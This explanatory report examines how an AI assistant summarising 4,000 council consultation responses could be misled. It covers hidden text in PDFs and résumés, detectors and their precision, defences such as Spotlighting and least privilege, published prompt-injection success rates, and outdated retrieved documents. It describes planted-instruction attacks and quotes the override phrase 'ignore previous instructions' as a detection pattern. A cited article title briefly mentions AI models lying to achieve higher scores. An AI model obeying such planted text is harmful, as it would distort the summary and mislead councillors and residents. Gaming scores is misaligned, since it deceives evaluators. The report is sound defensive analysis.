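| Average cost per file | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |

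At these rates, the first detector would check the council's 4,000 responses in an hour and a half for 40 cents. The second would take about 28 hours and cost about $54. The council could afford either, but 28 hours might be too long if the vote were the next day.

The precision figures come from a manual review. The team grouped the résumés by the detector that had flagged them, then looked for the reported text in each PDF and judged whether it was hidden and whether it was meant to manipulate.

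| Flagged by | Résumés | Reviewed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules and language model only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Vision-language model only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

If the samples are typical, the two detectors together found about 724 real cases, of which the first caught 94 per cent and the second 77 per cent. These figures overstate recall, the share of all real cases that a detector flags, because they leave out any cases that both detectors missed. A review of 100 résumés that neither had flagged found no real cases, but with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, the detectors would have missed some 1,800 résumés, more than twice as many as they found. The team calls its 1 per cent a conservative lower bound, but if about 14 per cent of the 2,030 flagged résumés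 were false alarms, the confirmed rate would be nearer 0.9 per cent.

The second detector's results also exclude many difficult files. About a quarter of the résumés in the matching product are missing from the comparison, mainly because the vision-language model timed out. This usually happened with very long résumés, such as those of more than 20 pages. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing one page at a time, which would shorten each request but require more of them.

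The council could reasonably run the rules on every file and use the vision-language model only on the files the rules flag. Every case in the sample that both detectors flagged was real, so staff could spend most of their time on files where the detectors disagree. This arrangement would miss the few cases that only the vision-language model catches.

### Why detectors that read only the text missed most cases

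The team also tested three general prompt-injection detectors, which examine only the extracted text, not the page. The test set contained 10,000 résumés, 100 of them with hidden text.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 58.3% | 7.0% | 0.79 seconds |
| PromptGuard | 45.5% | 5.0% | 0.03 seconds |
| DataSentinel | 0.9% | 87.0% | 1.14 seconds |

PromptArmor found 7 of the 100 and PromptGuard 5. DataSentinel found 87, but it also flagged more than 9,000 of the 9,900 harmless résumés, so fewer than 1% of its flags were correct. These detectors look for instructions, and most of the hidden text contained none. A hidden list of programming languages looks the same as a visible one once software has extracted it. However, the table does not show how much better the team's own two detectors are, because the 100 positive cases were ones that both had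 already found.

Text-only detectors can also miss hidden instructions. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with a hidden instruction. PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, found 25 per cent of the instructions in the test files. A detector that combined the text with information from the PDF, such as type size, colour and position, found 971 of 973 but also flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files (4 per cent). The same generator made all the PDFs, so the result may not hold for real documents. The detector did worse than chance at telling doctored files from harmless ones when tested on one kind of disguise that was absent from its training.

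The experiment shows why an organisation should run this check on the original file. If the council saved only the extracted text of each response, it could no longer tell which lines were visible to residents.

### Hidden text with an innocent explanation

Many documents contain hidden text that nobody meant as manipulation. In a review of 100 résumés that only the rules had flagged, 40 were false alarms. The false alarms included decorative words in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by conversion software, and oddly formatted headers and footers from templates. The vision-language model sometimes reported plainly visible text as hidden, especially in long documents.

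Other hidden text is there to help readers. Authors add descriptions to images for people who use screen readers, and presenters keep notes behind their slides. A scanned letter is a picture, so scanning software often adds an invisible layer of text to make it searchable. A check that flagged every invisible layer would flag most of the letters that a council scans. A useful check compares the layer with the picture. A protocol for journals, *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026), removes white and zero-size text automatically and logs everything removed. If a text layer does not match the page, the protocol refers it to a person, because the mismatch may be a sign of tampering. An image description has no visible text to compare it with, so somebody has to judge whether it describes the image.

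Liu and Ming measured how often ordinary PDFs trigger such alarms. Their scanner inspects a file's structure without rendering it, and takes less than 0.3 seconds on an academic paper, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering and OCR. It found signs of hidden text in 0.48 per cent of 5,000 PDFs from the web and 0.11 per cent of 4,722 academic papers. It also flagged 6.81 per cent of the academic papers for incomplete font information, which can make an extractor return the wrong letters. They inspected 30 of these papers and found them all harmless. They recommend using the scanner to decide which files need a full comparison, and advise against blocking a document on its result alone.

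Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, argues that hidden text in a résumé is suspicious whatever it says, but the false alarms in the hireEZ résumés suggest that it is only a reason to check further. He sensibly recommends sending flagged résumés to a person, with the evidence attached, instead of rejecting them, because unusual formatting often comes from an applicant's software or templates. Rejecting a flagged consultation response could likewise silence a resident because of a watermark, so the council could quarantine it instead, keeping it out of the model's context until someone has reviewed it. If the hidden text proved to be an attempt at manipulation, staff could remove it and still count what the resident had openly written.

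### Differences without any hidden text

A document can mislead a model even if every word in it is visible. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet that stores a budget of 1,000,000 but displays it as $1,000 because it shows figures in thousands. Common extraction programs pass on the stored number. Attackers can exploit this, and in tests it misled all four chat assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, in at least nine trials out of ten. It could also happen by accident. If the council's ridership report showed passengers in thousands under a heading that said so, an assistant might read the full number and multiply it by a thousand.

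Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem with formulas. An Excel file can store both a formula and the result of an earlier calculation. Excel recalculates the formula when it opens the file, but an extractor may return the old result. In their example, the person sees 57,299 and the model receives 92,874.

The order of the text can also change. In a two-column PDF, some extractors follow the order in which the file stores the words, which may differ from the order in which a person reads them. PhantomLint checks only whether each extracted word also appears in the image, so it would miss a change in order, as well as any visible text that the extractor left out. Li examined ten extractors for Office files and found 19 places in a file where at least one extractor picked up text that a person cannot see, and 12 where at least one left out text that a person can see. A thorough comparison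 therefore has to check for both added and missing text, and take account of numbers and word order.

The comparison also has to use the text that the assistant received. Liu and Ming tested ten PDF programs on 25 ways the page and the extracted text can differ. Adobe Acrobat was affected by 9 and Google's PDFium by 22. A council that checked its files with one program could therefore miss hidden text that the assistant's software would extract. If the vendor keeps no record of the extracted text, running several extractors reduces this risk but does not remove it.

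### Giving the model the rendered page

An organisation can avoid much of this by giving the model only images of the pages, not extracted text. Instructions or data that do not show in the images then cannot reach the model. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against such PDFs, provided the service applies it to every document.

A user may not be able to tell whether an AI service reads a PDF as images or extracts its text. When researchers uploaded short PDFs to the web version of Google's Gemini 3, none of the 25 differences between the visible pages and the extractable text affected its answers, which suggests that it was reading images. The result was the same at 40 and 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 of the 25 differences affected its answers, and the service gave no notice that it had changed its method. When the researchers used the same model through Google's interface for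 programmers, 12 differences affected its answers even with one-page files. A council that combined its consultation responses into one long PDF could therefore lose the protection of image reading without knowing it. Converting the pages to images before uploading them would be safer than relying on the service to do so.

Having a model read pages rendered as images also has disadvantages. Li estimates that extracting text is about a hundred times cheaper, and the difference grows with the length of the document. Extracted text also keeps table cells separate and is easier to index for search. A model given only images misses image descriptions, speaker notes and spreadsheet formulas, some of which the user may want it to read. It may also misread small print or a poor scan.

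An image can also contain more than a person notices. Murray's OCR software could read off-white letters that the eye could not, and a vision-language model might do the same.

Most importantly for the council, using images avoids hidden text without revealing it. The officer would not learn that someone had tried to influence the summary, and the original PDF would stay in the council's files. If a colleague later gave it to an assistant that extracts text, the hidden line would enter that assistant's context. The council could give the model images and still run the comparison on the original files, so that staff can find and remove any hidden text.

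### Visible text that misleads

Comparing the page with the extracted text cannot reveal misleading text that is in plain view. The six real documents that PhantomLint correctly did not flag all contained visible instructions to an AI. In Barach's test on 104 synthetic résumés, his detectors missed 4 of the 72 planted instructions. All four were in ordinary visible type and worded to avoid familiar phrases.

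He sees this as a dilemma for the attacker, who can defeat a check on wording by rewording the instruction, but can defeat a check for concealment only by leaving the instruction where people can read it. An applicant would hardly want a recruiter to find a note asking the software for top marks. But this argument assumes that somebody reads the page. The council is using an assistant because nobody has time to read 4,000 responses, so people might miss a visible instruction on the sixth page of a long letter.

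False claims are even harder to catch. If a resident falsely wrote in ordinary black type that the health centre runs its own minibus, the extracted text would match the page. A detector can look for the wording of a visible instruction, but exposing the minibus claim requires checking it against another source, such as the health centre. Barach leaves visible falsehoods out of his defence because he regards them as a problem of truthfulness.

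## Detecting instructions by their wording

A text screen searches a document's extracted text for sentences addressed to a machine. It checks visible as well as hidden text, so it may catch an instruction printed on the sixth page of a letter, which comparing the extracted text with the page would miss. But it detects only instructions, so it would miss a hidden claim that 400 neighbours support the cut, which reads like any other sentence. General detectors did badly on résumés for the same reason.

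### Phrase lists and trained classifiers

The simplest screen compares the text with a list of stored patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions", and returns any passage that matches. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes such a screen for a customer-service chatbot. It first converts unusual characters to standard ones, removes extra spaces and decodes passages written in a code such as Base64, so that simple disguises do not prevent a match. Depending on the strength of the match, it then passes the text on with a flag, replaces the suspicious part with a placeholder or rejects the whole message.

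Checking text against a list of known phrases is fast and catches copied wording, such as the templates that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. David C is wary of such lists because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways. The council's line of white text, for example, would match none of the usual patterns.

A trained classifier learns from examples of attacks and of harmless text. It gives each passage a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a passage counts as suspicious. Microsoft offers one called Prompt Shields, which it trained on known attack techniques in several languages and keeps updating. Classifiers can recognise some reworded attacks, but earlier research reviewed by Ahmed and colleagues found that their performance dropped sharply on variations they had not been trained on.

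Ahmed's team combined a phrase list and a classifier with source labels and a check of the answer. The whole system reduced the success rate of attacks from 71.4 to 11.3 per cent, with a false positive rate of 4.8 per cent. Both figures need caution because the team tested GPT-4o and two small open models, all of them now old, and its counts of attack samples don't match. The sources it lists add up to 2,240, but its breakdown by type adds up to 2,840. The harmless items were short, customer-style questions, whereas consultation responses are longer and full of demands. Residents address demands such as "Do not cut this route" and "Tell the committee to visit the health centre" to people, but they are still worded as instructions, so the council's false positive rate could well be higher.

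### A second model as judge, and tests with a known answer

A second language model can take account of what the user asked for. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, built a screen of this kind for agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. It works in four steps:

1. The first model reads the material and proposes an answer or an action.
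2. Software uses the attention weights, numbers inside a model that show how strongly each token influenced the output, to pick out the three short stretches of text that mattered most.
3. The second model receives those stretches, the user's task, the proposed action and a set of written rules. One rule defines an injection as text that takes control away from the original task. Another exempts instructions that the task itself requires.
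4. The second model returns a brief reason, a yes or no, and the exact instruction it found.

The quoted instruction gives an officer something to check, which a bare score does not. But each check takes 8.2 seconds on a data-centre processor, so the council's 4,000 responses would take about nine hours. The check also begins only after the first model has read the planted text. When Wang and colleagues gave the judge all the text instead of selected stretches, it did just as well on long government reports, so an organisation could probably run the judge on its files beforehand. The judge is still a language model reading the same text, so a planted instruction might mislead it too.

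In a known-answer test, the tester gives a model the passage to be checked along with a small task that has a fixed answer, such as repeating a code word. If the model returns the code word, the passage passes. If not, the tester assumes that an instruction in the passage has diverted the model. The test needs no list of phrases, but it works only if the planted text interferes with the task. The council's white line concerns only the contents of a summary, so a model might still repeat the code word, and the passage would pass.

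Wang's team compared several screens on the government reports, which a small open model had to summarise. Each attack tried to make the model do a different task, using either a direct instruction or a combination of techniques.

| Screen | Kind | Success of direct attacks | Success of combined attacks | Summary score, clean reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86% | 89% | 0.31 |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 86% | 83% | 0.31 |
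| PIGuard | Classifier | 80% | 75% | 0.31 |
| DataSentinel | Known-answer test | 12% | 4% | 0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Model as judge | 23% | 0% | 0.31 |
| AgentWatcher | Model as judge | 6% | 0% | 0.31 |

The two classifiers hardly helped with documents of this length. DataSentinel stopped most attacks, but the summary score for clean reports fell by three-quarters, presumably because it flagged so many clean reports as attacks. The judges did best, but their results may not apply to the council's problem, because a model that only shifts the emphasis of a summary has not performed a different task.

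### Forty instructions among 4,000 responses

Even a good screen produces many false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose 40 of the council's 4,000 responses contain an instruction to the assistant, and the screen has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It flags 36 of the 40, along with 1 per cent of the 3,960 harmless responses, which is about 40. Only 36 of the roughly 76 flags are therefore correct, a precision of about 48 per cent.

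In general, precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F), where p is the share of responses that contain an instruction, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. In the table, the screen stays the same and only the number of planted instructions changes.

| Responses with an instruction | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (10%) | 360 | 36 | 91% |
| 40 (1%) | 36 | 40 | 48% |
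| 4 (0.1%) | 3 or 4 | 40 | 8% |
| None | 0 | 40 | 0% |

If residents planted instructions as often as the job applicants in the hireEZ data, about one in 1,400, the council would have three responses with planted instructions and a precision of about 6 per cent. The council should expect forty flags even if nobody planted anything (last row), so that number alone is not evidence of an attack.

Better recall would barely improve precision. Even a screen that found all 40 planted instructions would have a precision of only 50 per cent. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise precision to 90 per cent. At the 4.8 per cent rate that Ahmed and colleagues measured, the council would have about 190 false flags and a precision of 16 per cent. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the false positive rate on documents like its own before asking how many attacks the product catches.

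A screen with a precision of 48 per cent can still save a great deal of work. At three minutes each, an officer would need just under four hours to read the 76 flagged responses, compared with 200 hours for all 4,000. The share of responses containing an instruction falls from 1 per cent overall to about 0.1 per cent among those the screen passed.

The saving depends on a person reading the flagged responses, but some products discard them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a test in which PromptGuard removed every email or document it flagged. Under one attack, the agent it protected completed the user's real task only 16.19 per cent of the time, because PromptGuard had removed data the agent needed. In the consultation, automatic removal would leave about 40 residents out of the summary, and they might not be a random 40. If a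 sentence in a campaign group's standard letter triggered the screen, every resident who sent that letter would be left out.

### Scoring web pages before the model reads them

Nobody can review each page by hand when an assistant searches the web during a task. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, propose a score that decides which search results may enter the context. It has three parts:

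- **Relevance (r):** how well the page matches the query, according to the search program.
- **Abuse (a):** signs that someone built the page to rank highly, such as repeated search terms, copied passages or keywords in the page's code.
- **Instruction likelihood (i):** how closely short runs of words and letters resemble known planted instructions.

The program scores each page with σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir), where r is the page's relevance and a and i measure suspicious signs. The weights b and β come from training examples, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The products ar and ir let suspicious signs count differently on a highly relevant page. The program checks the first 100 results in order, quarantines any page that scores above about 0.974 and stops when it has ten pages.

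The team set that threshold using a separate set of queries, allowing the program to quarantine at most 0.5 per cent of harmless results. On those queries, it quarantined 0.498 per cent of harmless results and caught 80 per cent of the doctored pages. In the final test, it quarantined 0.59 to 0.65 per cent of harmless results, slightly over the limit.

That test used 300 queries on a collection of scientific abstracts. For each query, the team made four kinds of doctored page and recorded how often these pages were among the ten that reached the context, a share it calls exposure. With BM25, a standard method that ranks pages by the words they share with the query, exposure fell from 0.94 to 0.16. The quality of results for ordinary queries hardly changed.

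The queries and the categories of planted instruction were new, but all four ways of constructing a page had appeared during development, so the result does not show how the score would handle an unfamiliar kind of page. The team did not test attackers who knew about the screen. It also could not show that the screen reduced the number of successful attacks, because in a follow-up with two small models and 104 cases, it could not confirm any successful attack even without the screen.

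The experiment suggests that wording is a weak signal by itself. Averaged over three search methods, a version that used only instruction likelihood left exposure at 0.42, compared with 0.15 for the full score. A version that used only the signs of abuse reached 0.14 but made ordinary search results noticeably worse. The comparison is rough because the versions had different rates of wrongful quarantine.

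Planted text is rare on the web, appearing on about one page in 124,000. If search results had the same rate, the program would quarantine more than 700 harmless pages for each real case. This usually does little harm to a search because the next result replaces the quarantined page, but the council cannot replace a resident it leaves out. Even for searches, Zhou and colleagues warn that a low average could hide repeated quarantine of the same publisher.

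### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The results above all come from attacks prepared in advance. He, Wang and colleagues found that defences do worse against attackers who adapt to them (*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, 2026). On one small model, the highest attack success rate against each defence rose on average from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. These averages cover several kinds of defence, not only text screens. Part of the rise may come from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones only 40, which the team had selected as vulnerable.

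A large number of test attacks is not much reassurance. In the research that Help Net Security describes, a team from the same universities used two automated tools to generate attacks for training a small model to resist them. One tool produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. In the worst case, new attacks then succeeded in 19 of 40 cases (47.5 per cent) against the version trained on the larger collection and 11 of 40 (27.5 per cent) against the version trained on the smaller one. The difference could be partly chance, although the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers think many attacks in the larger collection were the same idea in different words. A vendor that advertises thousands of test attacks should be able to say how many distinct techniques they represent.

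Public competitions provide a harder test because people keep trying new approaches. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one with British and American government institutes and several AI developers, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that every model failed at least some of the time. The US standards agency NIST found that attacks developed against the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A test made up of attacks that fooled a weak model may therefore be a poor measure of how well a strong model resists attack.

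### What developers report about current models

Developers publish the results of such tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The best figures have improved quickly. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the July card for Claude Opus 5, in which an attacker succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. Gray Swan's own tracker, launched in December 2026, also reports success within 15 attempts, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's best and worst results.

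| Model | Published | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | December 2026 | 94.3% |

The July and December tests may differ in content, so small differences between the two groups mean little, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large to explain that way. Nemotron is an open-weight model, meaning an organisation can download it and run it on its own computers. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 per cent for another open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A council that chose such a model to keep residents' letters off outside servers might be accepting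 much weaker protection against planted text. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so developers cannot train on them, even by accident.

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a company figure of 97.13 per cent, which would mean that about 3 per cent of indirect attacks succeeded. VentureBeat points out that the card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between an assistant and other services. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used tests, meaning that their scores were too high to distinguish the models.

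The attack success rate also depends on the setting and the number of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. For Opus 5 as a browser agent, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios.

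A resident normally gets one attempt and cannot see the summary before the vote, so the single-attempt rate is more relevant. But 40 residents with planted instructions make 40 attempts. If each attempt has a 0.2 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 8 per cent.

That estimate is probably too low for the council, because most of the tests involve an attacker trying to divert an agent to some other purpose. Hidden text written for the task itself succeeded far more often in Torrielli's experiments. Nobody has published a comparable test of current models on a consultation summary. The council could run a small test by planting harmless requests for emphasis in copies of old responses and comparing the summaries.

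### Reducing the risk that remains

David C regards prompt injection as a risk that organisations can reduce but not remove. He therefore advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop it, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk. He adds that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Screening for phrases can still be useful. A phrase list takes almost no computing power to run, and its flags alert staff to possible attempts to influence the result, which they could miss if the model silently ignored the instruction. Safeguards around a model can also greatly reduce the success rate of attacks. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 8.0 per cent for the model alone and 1.4 per cent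 with improved safeguards. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports 31.5 per cent without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them, in a different test. These figures cover the safeguards as a whole, so they do not show how much a text screen contributed.

An organisation can also mark outside text as untrusted. Microsoft describes three versions of its method, Spotlighting. The software can put a random marker before and after the document, insert a special character between all its words, or convert the whole document into a code the model can read, such as Base64. In each version, the operator's instructions tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Encoding distinguishes the document from other text most clearly, but it makes the document about a third longer and relies on the model to decode it correctly. Microsoft classes all three as probabilistic defences, which make an attack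 less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out.

Only limits on what the system can do provide a guarantee. Microsoft blocks certain kinds of links through which a manipulated assistant could leak data, and requires users to approve emails drafted by Copilot before they are sent. David C endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing.

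The council can apply this rule even though its assistant sends no emails and makes no payments. Each resident is entitled to express one opinion, so one response should not affect how the assistant treats the others. The council could have the assistant read each response in a separate session and choose a label from a fixed list, such as "supports the cut", "opposes it" or "unclear". Ordinary software would then count the labels. A planted instruction could falsify the label on its own response but not on the other 3,999. The method loses the residents' reasons, which councillors will probably want to see. If the assistant also wrote a sentence about each reason, a planted instruction could pass through that sentence into the next step. Staff would then have to screen those sentences too, or write that part of the summary themselves from a sample of the responses.

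## How outdated data gets into an answer

Screening text for hidden instructions cannot find outdated data, because an outdated report contains no instruction to detect. The council's ridership report became outdated on the day the health centre opened, although the file did not change. Outdated data can get into an answer in four ways.

| Route | What happens | How it could affect the council |
|---|---|---|
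| Model memory | The model answers from training data that predates a change | The assistant describes the rules on free bus travel as they stood before its knowledge cutoff |
| Lagging index | A source has changed, but the search index still holds the earlier copy | The council replaces its transport plan, and the assistant retrieves the previous one |
| Superseded documents | Old and new versions sit in the same collection | The assistant receives both plans and quotes the old one |
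| Withdrawn sources | A journal retracts a paper or a higher court overrules a judgment, but copies of the text stay the same | The assistant relies on a retracted study of rural bus use |

### Model memory and the stated cutoff

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, give an example of an answer based on outdated training data. They asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in manufacturing workers required action. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff. The model based its advice on higher limits from American workplace standards and did not mention that its information might be out of date. An EU rule does not by itself make an American standard obsolete, but a European employer who followed the advice could have missed the new limit.

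A model's information on a subject may stop well before the cutoff date its developer reports, so distrusting its answers only on later events may not be enough. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the reported cutoff from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that most closely matches what the model learned. The team collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so it should be lowest for the closest match. The team averaged the results for each month, leaving out the most extreme values, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

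The knowledge of three models trained on a collection called the Pile best matched Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. RedPajamas was trained on data that included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its knowledge best matched versions from 2019.

Cheng and colleagues found two causes. First, new releases of Common Crawl contain many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites. Second, the software that developers use to remove duplicates misses copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can remain beside the current one. A stated cutoff may therefore be the date of the newest text in the training data, while most of the text on a subject is years older.

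Those models are now old, but Pęzik and colleagues tested models released up to August 2025. They asked 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events, roughly seven for each week since 2021. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical procedure identified the dates when each tested model's average score changed sharply.

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Measured drops in knowledge |
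|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

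Asking a model is a poor way to find its knowledge cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave a date almost three years before the official one. The official date was also unreliable, since the model's knowledge dropped sharply ten months before it. The model declined to answer only 32 per cent of the questions about events after that drop. Its average score on them was 0.19 out of 2, so most of its answers must have been wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95 per cent of the questions about events after December 2024, which is much safer for the user.

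The earlier drops are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, long before it collapsed to 0.05 in December 2024. The team suggests that the model first learned from text up to early 2023 and later received a smaller amount of newer material. However, thirteen models from nine developers dropped in that same month in the team's results. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web may contain less text about later events.

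### An index that lags behind its sources

Giving an assistant a search tool helps only if the search returns current text. The search index may hold an old copy of a page, but this is hard to prove from outside because the user sees the answer and not the copy behind it. *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) describes a study of four assistants by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union. The errors included wrong answers about who was Pope and who was Chancellor of Germany. Both offices had changed hands in May 2025, so an outdated index could explain the mistakes, but so could old training data or an old news article that the search ranked first. The 45 per cent covers errors of every kind, so it does not show how often the assistants used outdated information.

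Pęzik and colleagues mention another possibility, that a model with a search tool may not detect that a question depends on the date. If the council's assistant described the old transport plan, only a record of what it retrieved would show whether the error came from the index.

### Old and new versions side by side

Even an up-to-date index can return an old document if nobody has removed it from the collection. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured how well search programs and language models cope when both versions are available. They built their test from monthly copies of Wikipedia, beginning with June to November 2024:

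1. Software compared each article with the next month's version and listed the sentences that had changed. Simple rules discarded spelling corrections and changes of pronoun.
2. A small model, trained on 2,000 examples that people had checked, discarded the remaining changes that did not alter a fact.
3. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a question that the old and new sentences answered differently, and a further check by a language model rejected unclear questions and inaccurate answers.

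Each of the 96,124 questions therefore has a current answer and at least one outdated answer, with a sentence from Wikipedia as evidence for each. The experiments used 10,000 of the questions.

Search programs were poor at separating the current and outdated versions. With BM25, the first five results included a current document for 87 per cent of the questions and an outdated one for 88 per cent. Penalising older documents in the ranking cut the share of questions with an outdated document to 50 per cent, but also cut the share with a current one to 70 per cent.

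A second stage then chose the best five passages from the first 20 documents, using embedding models, which match passages to a question by meaning. The team tried two models, BGE-Base and BGE-M3, with and without a reranker, a program that reorders the results. With every combination, the five included at least one outdated passage for 53 to 57 per cent of the questions. The penalised search had returned an outdated document for 59 per cent, so this stage did little to remove them.

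To test the language models separately, the team gave selected passages directly to two sizes of Llama 3.1 and to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. In the prompt, the team stated the current date and when each passage had last changed, and told the model to prioritize the newest information. The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers. In the remaining cases, the model responded that it was unsure.

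| Passages in the context | Llama 70B: correct / wrong | Llama 8B: correct / wrong | Qwen 7B: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current passage and six that do not help | 93 / 5 | 87 / 6 | 75 / 5 |
| One of the six replaced by the outdated passage, most relevant first | 80 / 16 | 70 / 21 | 54 / 21 |
| The same passages, newest first | 86 / 11 | 64 / 32 | 38 / 41 |
| The same passages, oldest first | 73 / 22 | 65 / 25 | 60 / 16 |

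When the most relevant passages came first, a single outdated passage reduced accuracy by 13 to 21 percentage points, even though the context still contained the correct answer. The paper's headline figure, a drop of at least 20 per cent, refers to a score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which fell by 24 to 37 points.

In HoH, wrong answers from Llama 70B rose from 5 to 16 per cent when the outdated passage replaced an unhelpful one. The outdated fact probably accounts for most of that increase, but this is an inference, because HoH counts all wrong answers together and does not record how often models gave the outdated answer.

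Sorting the passages by date does not reliably solve the problem. Putting the newest first gave Llama 70B its best result with an outdated passage present, but made Qwen wrong more often than right. The models also had trouble using the dates. Llama 8B recognised outdated information 58.5 per cent of the time and Qwen 41.3 per cent. Llama 70B answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly when it judged both passages correctly, and 25 per cent when it misjudged both.

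The results were much worse when the models were given an outdated passage without the current one. For questions about recent changes, they were also far worse than with no documents at all. Without documents, Qwen answered 2 per cent of the questions wrongly and declined nearly all the others. With an outdated passage and one unhelpful passage, it was wrong 71 per cent of the time. The rate rose from 15 to 80 per cent for Llama 8B and from 29 to 83 per cent for Llama 70B.

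All three models date from 2024, and the team did not test commercial models because of the cost. The largest model generally did best, so the models of 2026 may well cope better, but these results cannot show by how much. The test may also be unusually hard because the two versions of a Wikipedia article are nearly identical, though a council's old and new transport plans could be just as similar.

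### A figure that people misquote

Another figure is often cited as evidence that outdated documents are worse than none, but it does not measure their effect. *Stale Docs, Confident Answers* (tianpan.co, 2026) claims that "insufficient or outdated context" raises the rate of wrong answers from 10.2 to 66.1 per cent. It credits Google Research for the numbers, which are genuine.

Google's Gemma 2 27B gave wrong answers to 10.2 per cent of questions when it had no documents, and to 66.1 per cent when it had documents that did not contain enough information to answer. These figures are for that model only. They come from *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), which summarises the research paper *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

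Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. They allow that answer to be wrong, because a system that checks for sufficiency during use has no correct answer to compare it with. Suppose a resident asks how often the bus runs, and the assistant retrieves an old timetable showing a bus every 20 minutes. The timetable would normally count as sufficient even if the bus now runs once an hour. Many outdated documents would therefore not be among the insufficient contexts that produced the 66.1 per cent figure.

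Even as a measure of insufficient context, the comparison exaggerates the effect of the documents. The lower figure covers all the questions in the set, while the higher one covers only those for which the search did not find enough information, and those questions may have been harder anyway. The result also depends heavily on the questions and the model. On a smaller, hand-labelled set, Gemma was wrong 34.6 per cent of the time with insufficient context, GPT-4o 15.4 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 40.4 per cent.

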